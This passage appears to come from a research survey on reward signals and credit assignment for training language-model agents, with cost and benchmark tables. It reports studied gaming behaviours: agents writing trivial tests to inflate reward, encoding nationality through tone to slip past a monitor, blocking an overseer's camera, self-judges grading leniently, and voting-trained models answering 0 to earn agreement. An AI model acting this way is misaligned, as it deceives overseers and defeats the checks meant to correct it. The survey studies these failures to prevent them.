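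In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward if the tests were valid and correct, and another for the share of them its code passed. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the code then passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours the trivial tests (0.9 + 1 = 1.9) over the thorough ones (0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5). MONA trains the test-writing step on the first reward alone, which is 0.9 in both cases, so the agent has no incentive to make the tests easy.

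With ordinary training, the agent learned to write trivial tests, which earned it a high reward, but it did badly on separate tests that it never saw. The MONA agent earned less reward but solved the problems better. Both methods used the same rewards, and the pattern held across ten runs of each. However, to leave room for improvement, the researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

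In a second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on the form didn't affect its results.

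The third experiment was a grid world, monitored by a camera, in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. An agent that blocked the camera with one box could push both in and score twice. MONA prevented this. Agents that optimised more steps ahead were more likely to block the camera, but when the overseer's foresight was poor, they needed the longer horizon to complete the task at all.

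MONA's protection disappears if the approval depends on results. In the loan task, the researchers scored each summary by letting a frozen copy of the agent make the decision and checking whether it was right. The agent soon learned to encode nationality in the summaries for the frozen copy to use. This seriously restricts MONA's use with long-horizon agents, because most of the step signals that help such agents, including critics, sampled continuations and hindsight estimates, depend on results. A judge that scores each turn before seeing what follows would preserve the protection, but DM-PRM's judge wouldn't, since it is told whether the attempt succeeded.

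The method also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. The programming agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. An agent still has an incentive to make a bad step look good to the overseer.

The main objection to MONA is that an agent trained with it can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players took it for a blunder, and an overseer would have marked it down. The researchers reply that the rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins must be good, but when the reward is imperfect, a baffling strategy that scores well may be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer can't tell which. They accept that agents trained with MONA will usually earn less reward than those trained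 ordinarily, and they don't recommend it for today's systems, for which they advise better monitoring first.

Some coding hacks are the multi-step kind that MONA targets. An agent may find an answer in one turn and submit it in a later one, so the search earns nothing until the submission is rewarded. Under MONA, the search would be reinforced only if the overseer approved of it. But MONA's language-model experiments had only two steps each. In a software repair of 84 turns, the overseer would have to forecast the value of every turn, and even the best judge in AgentProcessBench failed to locate the first error correctly about a third of the time.

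## Which signal trains better agents, and what does it cost?

A developer choosing between a self-judged signal and an outside scorer would want to see both used to train the same model on the same tasks with the same compute. The papers that introduced Self-Guide, RePro, HCAPO, DM-PRM and ProVer do not make this comparison. Wang et al. and Ma et al. compare their self-judging agents with group-based methods such as GRPO, but not with agents trained by a critic or a PRM. Fan et al. and Jung et al. test outside judges but do not compare them with a self-judged signal.

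Tan and colleagues come closest to directly comparing self-judged credit with a critic. Their method, HCAPO, computes credit from the policy's own probabilities, and they list its success rates beside those of PPO with a critic.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| PPO with a critic | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
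| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |

HCAPO leads in every column, but Tan and colleagues ran only HCAPO. They copied the other two rows from Feng and colleagues' GiGPO paper, whose settings they matched. The critic trained a much worse agent than GRPO with a 1.5B model but a slightly better one with a 7B model. With the larger model, HCAPO's lead over the critic shrank from 32.6 to 11.0 points on ALFWorld and from 17.0 to 5.1 on WebShop. Two sizes don't establish a trend, but they are a reason not to dismiss critics based on results from the smallest models.

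### A contest between outside signals

Jung and colleagues tested several outside signals under the same conditions. Each run had 100 training steps, normally with 128 attempts per step, and used four GPUs to generate attempts and four to train. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B on household tasks and on questions that require searching. SPO-tree splits each attempt into a tree of branches and compares their success rates.

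| Method | ALFWorld success (%) | Minutes per training step | Search accuracy (%) | Minutes per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8 | 3.39 | 40.9 | 1.39 |
| SPO-tree | 92.3 | 7.18 | 42.9 | 4.65 |
| SPO-chain | 94.3 | 6.73 | 39.9 | 4.77 |
| CriticSearch | 95.3 | 4.64 | 43.5 | 3.25 |
| ProVer | 98.3 | 3.73 | 47.0 | 2.25 |

Using more time and tokens did not reliably produce a better agent. On ALFWorld, SPO-chain took twice as long as GRPO and generated 78 per cent more tokens, but gained only half a point. ProVer took 10 per cent longer and gained 4.5 points. On the search task, ProVer gained 6.1 points but took 62 per cent longer. Its policy generated only 17 per cent more tokens there, so token counts alone would have badly understated the extra time.

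The two methods that use a judge also differ in how much it costs. On ALFWorld, the judge cost 17.3 cents per training step for CriticSearch and 4.0 cents for ProVer, because CriticSearch uses it to label all eight attempts in a group and ProVer uses it on only one. On WebShop, CriticSearch's judge was cheaper, at 8.5 cents compared with 10.8 for ProVer's.

Zhang asks more broadly whether a developer with a fixed amount of compute should run more attempts with crude credit or fewer attempts with precise credit. Zhang found no systematic answer in work published up to July 2026, but conjectures that precise credit becomes the better choice as tasks get longer.

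Jung and colleagues' control experiment partly answers the question for tasks of up to 50 turns. ProVer's continuations added 9 to 40 per cent more attempts, depending on the model and the task. Given the same number of extra attempts, GRPO did not improve on average. The control favoured GRPO in one respect, because its extra attempts ran from the beginning while ProVer's continuations started partway through. The control did not give GRPO anything to match the cost of the judge, but that cost was only a few cents per step and would have bought little.

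### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

Without a direct comparison, a developer might measure each new signal against a shared baseline, GRPO or GiGPO. That requires the baseline to perform equally well in every paper. The table gives the success rates that four groups report for these baselines with Qwen2.5 models. Feng and colleagues' figures are as reproduced by Tan and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues' figures are averages over late checkpoints.

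| Baseline, model and benchmark | Feng and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1.5B, ALFWorld | 72.8 | 66.3 | – | – | 6.5 |
| GRPO, 1.5B, WebShop | 56.8 | 59.1 | 62.8 | – | 6.0 |
| GRPO, 7B, ALFWorld | 77.6 | – | – | 83.6 | 6.0 |
| GRPO, 7B, WebShop | 66.1 | – | 64.0 | 65.6 | 2.1 |
| GiGPO, 1.5B, ALFWorld | 86.7 | 86.3 | 84.4 | – | 2.3 |
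| GiGPO, 1.5B, WebShop | 65.0 | 66.1 | 59.8 | – | 6.3 |
| GiGPO, 7B, ALFWorld | 90.8 | – | 90.1 | – | 0.7 |
| GiGPO, 7B, WebShop | 72.8 | – | 71.8 | – | 1.0 |

Half of these ranges are about six points, as large as many of the gains reported for new methods. With the 1.5B model on WebShop, HCAPO's gain over GRPO is 11.7 points when measured against Feng and colleagues' baseline, but it would be 5.7 against Ma and colleagues' baseline.

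Self-Guide and RePro both reached 80.5 per cent on WebShop with Qwen2.5-7B, which Self-Guide reports as a gain of 14.9 points and RePro as a gain of 5.8. Plain GRPO reached 80.1 per cent with a 7B model in the iStar experiments, so a developer who compared only final scores would conclude that neither self-judged signal helped.

Part of the difference comes from which checkpoint a paper reports. For GRPO with the 7B model on WebShop, Ma and colleagues report 73.3 per cent at the best checkpoint and a late average of 64.0 per cent. The iStar figure is 16 points above that late average, but it uses each run's best validation score.

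The tests also differ. Fan and colleagues used a version of WebShop with 1,000 products and 6,910 shopping goals, and most of their test goals also appear in training. Jung and colleagues trained on 10,587 goals and tested on 500 others. Their GRPO agent scored 45.7 per cent with Qwen3.5-4B, well below the 59.1 per cent that Fan and colleagues got from an older model less than half the size. Differences in goals, prompts and training length probably explain this gap better than ability does.

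Comparing gains within each paper removes some of these problems, but a weak baseline leaves more room for improvement. With the same judge, DM-PRM added 23.7 points to GRPO on ALFWorld's familiar rooms and 4.9 points to GiGPO.

### What papers report about budgets and chance

Zhang checked the full text of 42 papers on credit assignment to see how many report the information needed for a fair comparison. Fifteen of the papers concern reasoning, 23 concern agents at least in part, and 4 concern groups of agents.

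| Question | Result among 42 papers |
|---|---|
| Is there a matched baseline that credits whole attempts? | 40 yes, 2 no |
| Do the compared methods share model, data and budget? | 19 fully, 21 partly, 2 not applicable |
| Is there a test that removes the credit method? | 39 yes, 3 no |
| What does the paper say about the method's added cost? | 21 give a figure, 2 a substitute figure, 12 only a description, 6 nothing, 1 not applicable |
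| How does the paper measure chance variation? | 10 repeat training, 7 repeat only the evaluation, 2 use another statistical test, 2 are unclear, 21 report nothing |

The papers are weakest at accounting for chance variation between training runs. Three quarters of them report no repeated runs, so they can't show whether a second run would produce an equally good agent. Repeated runs are more common in the agent papers (9 of 27) than in the reasoning papers (1 of 15).

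The 42 papers are not a random sample, and the audit measures what they report, not how good their methods are. An earlier version of the survey included a table of reported gains, but Zhang removed it, judging that the models, budgets and tests differ too much for a valid ranking.

### Small models and short tasks

Much of the evidence comes from small models and short tasks, so even perfectly matched experiments of this kind would leave open whether the results hold for larger models and longer tasks. The agents trained with Self-Guide, RePro, HCAPO, DM-PRM and ProVer had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Their attempts lasted at most 50 turns in ALFWorld, 30 in ScienceWorld and 15 in most of the WebShop experiments, while software repairs can take more than 100. Z.ai used critics to train agents on long software tasks, but the published experiments compare them with group-based training,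 not with self-judgement.

ALFWorld scores also have little room left to improve. RePro's best 7B checkpoint solved all 256 test tasks, so training with a better signal could not have raised its score.

Scale could shift the comparison in either direction. A larger policy should label its own steps more accurately than these 1.5B agents do, so an outside judge would add less. But it may also be better at finding ways to inflate its own grades. The 1.5B results don't show which effect is stronger.

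### Five kinds of cost

The resources each signal requires are easier to compare than success rates, because many of them follow from how the signal works. They can include labels, extra runs in the environment, extra model calls, memory for a second network, and updates to the scorer as the policy changes.

| Signal | Labels | Extra environment runs | Extra model work | Memory | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
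| Self-judged | None, or a warm-up set | None after any warm-up | An assessment per turn or per attempt | No second network | Scorer changes with the policy |
| Critic | Outcomes only | None after any pretraining | Scoring and training passes | A second network in training | Continuous training |
| Trained PRM | Outcomes, rankings, demonstrations or human labels | Attempts to learn from | A scoring pass per step or per attempt | A second network | Retraining on new attempts |
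| Prompted judge | None, but the prompt needs testing | None | One or more requests per attempt | None locally if a service runs it | Fixed model, new prompt for each environment |
| Branching rollouts | None | Continuations from saved states | Every policy turn in those continuations | No second network, but saved states | None, since continuations use the current policy |

Labels can depend on a large amount of earlier training that is easy to overlook. RePro's warm-up, for example, relies on agents already trained with GiGPO, so a developer starting from nothing would have to do that training first. But the warm-up set can be reused. When Ma and colleagues gave the 7B agent's attempts to the smaller models, the 1.5B agent's best score rose from 81.6 to 83.6 per cent and the 3B agent's fell only from 83.6 to 82.8.

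A prompted judge doesn't need labels, but a person has to do some work to set it up. For ALFWorld, Fan and colleagues tested their question for the judge on 240 attempts before using it. WebShop took more effort because the site returns the same page with no message when the agent clicks on something that isn't there. They had to write code that adds a note to the log whenever a click has no effect.

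Memory matters most for a critic. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's records, so a critic with 7 billion parameters adds about 112 gigabytes, before counting the memory for the text it processes. A frozen PRM of the same size needs about 14 gigabytes because it stores only 16-bit weights. Freezing part of the critic, as SAO does with the attention layers, reduces the memory needed. Tan and colleagues cite a critic's memory use as a reason to avoid one but don't measure it.

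A policy that scores itself needs the least upkeep, although its scores may become more lenient over time. A fixed judge avoids that drift but makes training depend on an outside service. If Fan and colleagues' program couldn't reach the judge, it retried and then stopped the run, because continuing without scores would have reduced the method to plain GRPO.

Self-Guide adds a cost that continues after training, because the agent still writes an assessment before every action and its users pay for those calls. A developer can discard a critic, PRM or judge once the agent is trained. RePro's agent also keeps estimating its progress, but it writes the estimate in the same response as the action, and only training requires the reflection at the end.

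### The bill for 1,000 attempts

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 attempts of 50 turns each, in 125 groups of eight. The table shows how much work each signal adds to the policy's 50,000 turns.

| Signal | Added work |
|---|---|
| Self-Guide | 50,000 short assessments |
| RePro | 1,000 reflections, and an estimate within each existing turn |
| HCAPO | Up to 50,000 scoring passes that write no text |
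| Critic | 1,000 scoring passes and at least 1,000 training passes over whole attempts |
| Trained PRM | 1,000 scoring passes over whole attempts, or 50,000 over single steps |
| DM-PRM | 3,000 requests to the judge |
| ProVer | About 90 to 400 continuations, and 6 to 25 sessions with the judge |
| Branching after every turn | 392,000 continuations |

The entries for a critic and a PRM that scores whole attempts are based on attempts that fit into one context window. The entry for a trained PRM does not include the attempts used to train it.

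These units require very different amounts of compute. The policy has to process the trajectory so far before each of Self-Guide's short assessments. HCAPO's scoring passes require less compute, taking 8.3 per cent of training time.

DM-PRM's judge answers up to 24 questions per request, so a 50-turn attempt needs three requests. At the reported price of $0.039 per 1,000 steps, scoring all 50,000 steps costs $1.95. Fan and colleagues found that a leading general-purpose language model costs tens to hundreds of times more than their judge on tests of locating errors. At those ratios, the same job would cost about $20 to several hundred dollars.

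ProVer's figures depend on how often a group qualifies for a test, because each tested group needs 16 continuations. In Jung and colleagues' runs, the average over all groups, tested or not, was between 0.74 and 3.16 extra continuations per group, or about 90 to 400 for 125 groups. Branching after each of the first 49 turns requires far more, since eight continuations per turn add up to 392 for every attempt. If all of them run to turn 50, they add 9.8 million policy turns across all attempts, 196 times as many as the original attempts took.

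### When the environment is slow

Model calls take up only part of the time an agent spends on a task. Zhang notes that resetting an environment, such as by starting a browser or loading a codebase, can take from seconds to minutes. The agent then has to wait for the environment to respond to each action.

The table below uses invented but plausible times. The policy takes two seconds to write an action and one second to write an assessment. The fast environment responds instantly, as a text game would. The slow one takes 10 seconds per reply, as a short test suite might, and 30 seconds to start or restore. ProVer's continuations are assumed to last 25 turns. The hours are machine time, which a developer can spread over many machines.

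| Work | Fast environment | Slow environment |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 original attempts | 28 hours | 175 hours |
| Self-Guide's 50,000 assessments | 14 hours more (50%) | 14 hours more (8%) |
| ProVer with 400 continuations | 6 hours more (20%) | 37 hours more (21%) |
| Branching after every turn | 5,400 hours more | 35,900 hours more |

An assessment takes one second however slow the environment is, so its share of the total time falls from a half to a twelfth when the environment is slower. A continuation repeats the environment's delays, so its share hardly changes. In the slow case, the environment accounts for 84 per cent of the time spent on the original attempts. Self-judgement, a critic or a prompted judge then adds comparatively little time, while branching multiplies the time spent waiting for the environment.

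A similar effect appears in measured times even on ALFWorld, a fast simulator. SPO-tree's policy wrote 35 per cent fewer tokens than GRPO's, but each training step took more than twice as long. Jung and colleagues suspect the delay came from restoring saved states and running the branches one after another.

By the same arithmetic, a signal that teaches an agent to finish sooner reduces the number of environment steps used in training. In Fan and colleagues' three ALFWorld comparisons, training with DM-PRM used 35 to 37 per cent fewer environment steps than GRPO did on the same games. The runs took 8 to 14 per cent less time, including time spent waiting for the judge, which cost about $19 per run. The agent also learned in fewer attempts, reaching 80 per cent success in validation after 70 training steps, compared with 120 for GiGPO. GRPO did not reach that level in 150.

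In the first of those comparisons, DM-PRM saved 290,000 steps. At the slow environment's 12 seconds per turn, that would be about 970 hours of machine time. The saving depends on how episodes end in ALFWorld, where a failing agent typically wanders until the turn limit and a successful one stops early. In software repair, an agent that learns to do the task properly may take more turns than one that gives up, because it runs more tests.

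## What can replace a checkable outcome in open-ended tasks?

In nearly all the training methods compared so far, a program checks the result at the end of each attempt, for example by looking up which shirt the agent bought in the shop's records or by running a test suite. Other tasks, such as writing a report on treatments for a rare disease, designing a web page or calming an angry customer, have no reference answer or test that settles whether the agent did well. Researchers call these *open-ended tasks*. A person or a model has to judge the result, and that judgement becomes the final reward.

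Errors in a judge's score undermine most ways of dividing credit among turns. If a judge wrongly gives a report 0.9 out of 1, a critic trained on that score learns to predict 0.9, and the advantages computed from its predictions spread the judge's error over the turns.

| Signal | What it relies on | What remains in an open-ended task |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, GiGPO, ProVer | Final rewards | They can use a judge's scores, but inherit its errors |
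| ECA | The reference answer | Nothing, because there is no answer to score |
| HCAPO | Successful attempts | A judge must decide which attempts succeeded |
| RePro | A known outcome | Hindsight estimates with no result to look back from |
| Self-Guide | The policy's own labels | The labels, with no real outcome to outweigh them |
| ReBel | What the environment shows | Its belief checks, which don't measure progress |
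| Final-state checks | Written rules | The parts of the task that rules can cover |

Customer service outcomes can often be only partly checked. In the hotel-booking test, the records show whether the agent changed the room without approval, but not whether the traveller understood its explanation. Some credit methods can use judgements without modification. Liu and colleagues showed this with iStar, which learned step rewards from GPT-4o's grades. It is harder to get judgements good enough to be worth dividing among the steps.

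### Criteria for each question

A judge can also mark research reports against a rubric, as SWE-TRACE's does for software repairs. For the report on a rare disease, the criteria might be to name the approved drug, to cite a trial for each claim, and not to recommend a drug that regulators have withdrawn. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes reports with citations. The score of report y is

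S = Σ wₖJ(rₖ, y) / (sum of the positive weights)

where J is the judge's mark for criterion rₖ, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and wₖ is the criterion's weight, which is negative for faults. Suppose the three criteria have weights of 2, 1 and −1. A report that names the drug, cites trials for only some claims and recommends the withdrawn drug scores (2 + 0.5 − 1) / 3 = 0.5.

The rubric can contain information the agent lacked. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes criteria from what it finds. During training, it reads a group of the agent's reports and the searches behind them. It then adds criteria for strengths the rubric missed and for new faults, such as copying sources word for word to raise the citation score. A program drops criteria on which every report gets the same mark and keeps those on which marks vary most.

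The table shows scores on four sets of research questions. ScholarQA covers scientific literature, and the other sets are named for their subjects. The agent started from Qwen3-8B, so in the run that used Qwen3-8B as the judge, the judge was no stronger than the agent.

| Stage | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
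| 1,000 steps, Qwen3-8B as judge | 85.3 | 39.7 | 69.2 | 39.1 |
| 1,000 steps, GPT-4.1 models as judges | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 |
| Final agent, GPT-4.1 models as judges | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need a strong commercial judge. After 1,000 steps, however, almost all the gain with the weaker judge, Qwen3-8B, was on ScholarQA. The large gains on other benchmarks came from longer training with the GPT models, and no run with Qwen3-8B was as long.

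The source of the criteria also affects how much training helps. In a shorter comparison, training on one general rubric for all questions barely changed the average score, from 54.7 to 54.8. Criteria a model wrote from memory raised it to 55.6, and criteria it wrote after searching raised it to 56.7. Letting the criteria change during training added up to two more points.

Language models also graded these tests against rubrics, so part of the improvement could come from the agent learning what such judges score highly. Its results on short questions with known answers are therefore better evidence. Reinforcement learning used only long reports, yet the average score on three sets of short questions rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent. Most of the gain came from one set, WebWalker, where the score rose from 31.9 to 39.0 per cent.

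Later work also builds rubrics from evidence. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model research each question before writing the criteria. It reports that agents trained this way on only 1,000 to 3,000 examples outperformed other trained agents. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a judge mark each criterion from 0 to 4 and adds smaller rewards for format, citations and sufficient searching. The reward for searching could encourage needless searches if it had much weight.

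### From a rubric to single steps

A rubric score for the whole report gives every search in the attempt the same credit. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, have the judge cite the steps responsible for each verdict, then use the citations to divide the credit. The judge first writes criteria from the task and from each of six attempts at it. A program merges them and discards any criterion that every attempt passes. If an attempt passes p of the remaining criteria and fails f, its reward is

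R = (p − f) / (p + f)

Criteria that don't apply to an attempt don't count. GRPO turns the rewards into an advantage A for each attempt, and DRACO redistributes it. The quality Q of a step is the share of passes among the verdicts that cite it. Its weight w is Q if A is positive or zero and 1 − Q if A is negative. The tokens in step j then get the advantage

aⱼ = A × Nwⱼ / (nⱼ Σw)

where nⱼ is the number of tokens in the step and N the number in all steps.

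Suppose an agent makes an attempt with four steps of equal length and changes the traveller's hotel room without approval. The attempt passes two criteria and fails three, so its reward is −0.2, and its advantage within the group is −1.

| Step | Verdicts that cite it | Quality | Weight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the booking | 1 pass | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes the room | 1 fail | 0 | 1 | −1.6 |
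| Refunds the difference | 1 fail | 0 | 1 | −1.6 |
| Tells the traveller it is done | 1 pass, 1 fail | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 |

The four advantages average −1, so their total is the same as under GRPO. Training no longer discourages the lookup, but it doesn't reinforce it either, because a step's advantage never has the opposite sign to the attempt's. If the judge misjudges the whole attempt, dividing the credit among its steps can't correct the error.

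Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, the set of simulated personal apps. AppWorld has unit tests for every task, but the rubric-trained agents never received the results during training, so the tests could be used to check whether the agents had learned the right thing. The table gives success rates in per cent, including on bank customer service tasks that were not part of training.

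| Training reward | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, harder | Banking service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| The unit tests | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Fixed rubric, step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| Changing rubric | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| Changing rubric, step credit (DRACO) | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |
| DRACO with the policy as judge | 81.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |

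Every rubric roughly matched or beat the real tests. One likely reason is that a rubric can still rank the six attempts when all of them pass the tests or all fail. A fixed rubric gradually loses this advantage. Agents trained on one passed about 95 per cent of its criteria within 25 steps. With changing rubrics, the average pass rate over training stayed at 67 to 74 per cent.

The ranking of the rubric methods is less certain. DRACO beat the unit tests by about nine of the 168 normal tasks, and by only 1.6 points on the harder ones. Each setting had a single training run. Random rewards also raised success on the normal tasks to 74.0 per cent, so nearly a third of DRACO's 15.9-point gain may not come from the rubric's content. With an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, DRACO reached 62.9 per cent, below the 66.2 reported for SALT, a step-credit method that uses the real outcomes.

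### When the policy marks its own work

In the last row of the table, the policy wrote the rubrics and graded its own attempts. This cut the cost of judging from $1,607 to $316 for 100 training steps, and the agent did about as well as the one trained on unit tests.

To compare the self-judge with the original judge, GPT-5.4, Gandhi and colleagues had the policy repeat the marking with one quick call per attempt. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 89.4 per cent of the verdicts, whereas a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 72.0 per cent. Its errors were mostly lenient. It passed 30.4 per cent of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, but failed only 1.3 per cent of those that GPT-5.4 had passed.

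To guard against leniency during training, each attempt was marked three times and passed only if all three calls passed it. If the errors were independent, this would reduce false passes from 30.4 to 2.8 per cent, but calls to the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

Comparing answers in pairs is another defence against leniency. *AudioRSI* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about sound recordings, has the policy compare its own reasoned answers this way. An answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, with ties counting as half. If the verdict doesn't depend on the order of the two answers, their scores in each comparison add up to one, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5. The policy can't raise that average by judging every answer generously, but it can still learn to favour a style over substance.

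*AudioRSI* adds this comparison reward to a check of the final answer, with equal weight. If the check gives 1 or 0, a wrong answer that wins every comparison gets the same total reward as a right answer that loses every one. An open-ended task has no checkable answer, so only the comparison reward would remain.

A policy that writes its own criteria can also make them easy to satisfy. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the model writes a rubric before it answers, then earns reward for satisfying it. The researchers note that it could write a few trivial criteria and pass them all, so they also reward answers that satisfy an independent rubric. They expect this to improve the model's own criteria indirectly.

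*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a model to judge its own mathematical proofs, for which checking the final answer isn't enough. DeepSeek first trained a language model as a verifier that looks for flaws in proofs. The verifier can report flaws that don't exist, so a second check, *meta-verification*, tests whether the reported flaws are real. The model that writes proofs then learns to find and fix flaws in its own work before submitting it.

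As the proofs become harder, DeepSeek uses more computation to verify them and trains the verifier on the results as new labels, without further human annotation. As with CAPO's votes, repeated checks don't catch a flaw that the verifier always misses, so the new labels would contain the same error.

A program can check only part of web design. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trains a critic to read a page's source code and predict which of the client's requirements the page meets. Browser tests supply the correct answers. Once the critic can diagnose pages reliably, training also rewards it when its advice leads to a page that does better on the same tests. Training diagnosis first prevents the critic from earning reward for advice that happens to help despite a wrong diagnosis.

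### Training the judge alongside the agent

A judge with fixed weights can fall behind the policy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, train both together. For each step, a separate language model gives three verdicts, each +1 for a good step or −1 for a bad one. The reward for step i is

Rᵢ = O + λ × (average of the three verdicts)

where O is the real outcome, +1 or −1, and λ is normally 1. The policy learns by comparing Rᵢ across attempts at the same step number. The judge earns Rᵢ multiplied by its verdict, so it gains by saying +1 when Rᵢ is positive and −1 when it is negative.

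Suppose an attempt succeeds but two of the three verdicts call one of its steps bad. Then Rᵢ = 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The +1 verdict gets a reward of 0.67 and the other two get −0.67 each, so training moves the judge towards the minority view. With λ at 1, the verdicts can bring Rᵢ to zero but can't give it the opposite sign from the outcome. The judge therefore learns whether a step leads to success more often than to failure, which is close to what a critic learns.

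The researchers also adapt the tasks. When the policy's success rate on a task is above 80 per cent or below 20 per cent, another model uses the judge's comments to rewrite the task. A program accepts the new version only if the policy's success rate moves in the intended direction and stays within bounds. The table shows success rates as each part is added to the training.

| What training changes | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | Desktop, familiar | Desktop, new |
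|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.0 | 44.9 | 40.4 | 16.1 |
| Policy | 51.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 19.8 |
| Policy and judge | 55.6 | 61.8 | 49.6 | 20.0 |
| Policy, judge and tasks | 60.2 | 63.6 | 52.1 | 21.3 |

Training the judge helped on ALFWorld but made little difference on desktop tasks, where it added 1.3 points on familiar tasks (three more of the 230) and 0.2 points on new ones.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a policy only on the step verdicts of a judge that had already been through this process. It did better than a policy trained on outcomes alone. People usually have to write a checking script for each desktop task, so such a judge could save a great deal of work. But the judge had learned from the verdicts of those same scripts. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can replace a check it has learned from, but leaves open how it would do on tasks that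 never had one.

### When agreement is the only reward

A policy can also supply its own reward without a judge or a rubric. In *majority voting*, it answers a question several times, and every attempt that gives the most common answer earns a reward of 1. Other methods reward answers in which the policy is confident. Voting doesn't apply directly to research reports, because two reports never match word for word. Most of the experiments use mathematics, where researchers can compare the self-made reward with the true answers.

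*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that training a model on answers chosen by vote at first improved it about as much as training on the true answers. At its best, the model scored roughly twice as high on unseen problems as before training. With more training its performance collapsed, while a model trained on the true answers kept improving.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports the same rise and fall. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 17,000 problems. On three sets of competition problems, training with the voting reward matched or beat training with the true answers early on. Later, the voting reward kept rising while the share of correct rewards and the model's scores fell. The researchers also varied four training settings across five self-made rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even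 the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, reports one voting run in which the reward's accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within some 260 steps.

A wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards, which helps explain the early success. Suppose the right answer is 24 and eight attempts give 12, 12, 15, 18, 20, 30, 36 and 40. The vote picks 12, which is wrong, but the other six attempts correctly earn 0. *Checking the Checkers* cites a case in which only 37 per cent of the voted labels but 92 per cent of the rewards were correct at the start of training.

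Training then removes this protection by making the answers more alike. If seven attempts later give 12 and one gives the correct answer, 24, all eight rewards are wrong, and GRPO assigns the correct attempt an advantage of −2.65.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* derives how quickly this happens. Let p be the probability of the majority answer and β the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The best policy under the voting reward gives that answer the probability

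p′ = pe^(1/β) / (pe^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In theory, each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not the answer is right. If the factor is 3, an answer with a probability of 40 per cent rises to 67, then 86, then 95 per cent. In practice, each update raises the odds by less. When a model was trained separately on each of 25 problems with a reward for confidence, it kept its original answer on 22 of them, right or wrong, and its confidence in that answer rose.

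A policy rewarded when its attempts agree may eventually ignore the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained for 846 steps on science problems with rewards based on voting. It worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All its attempts agreed, so each earned the full reward.

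Rewards for confidence fail in different ways depending on the formula. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens favours short answers, because ten tokens with probability 0.9 each give a product of 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token favours repetition, because a model assigns high probability to a phrase it has already written several times.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

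Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why large numbers of wrong labels do little harm at first. Each update combines the effects of many problems on the same weights. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own contribution to the update accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore matters only if it pushes the weights in the same direction as other wrong labels.

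The researchers measure the part of the update that points away from the update the true answers would give. Relative to the size of that true update, its square is

R² = ε(sₑ²/s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share with wrong labels. The typical sizes of the errors and the true terms are sₑ and s_g, and ρₑ and ρ_g measure how far each kind points in a shared direction. If sₑ = s_g, ε = 0.2, ρ_g = 0.02 and the errors share no direction (ρₑ = 0), R falls from 0.18 with 256 problems to 0.06 with 2,560. If ρₑ is 0.04 instead, R falls only from 0.31 to 0.29.

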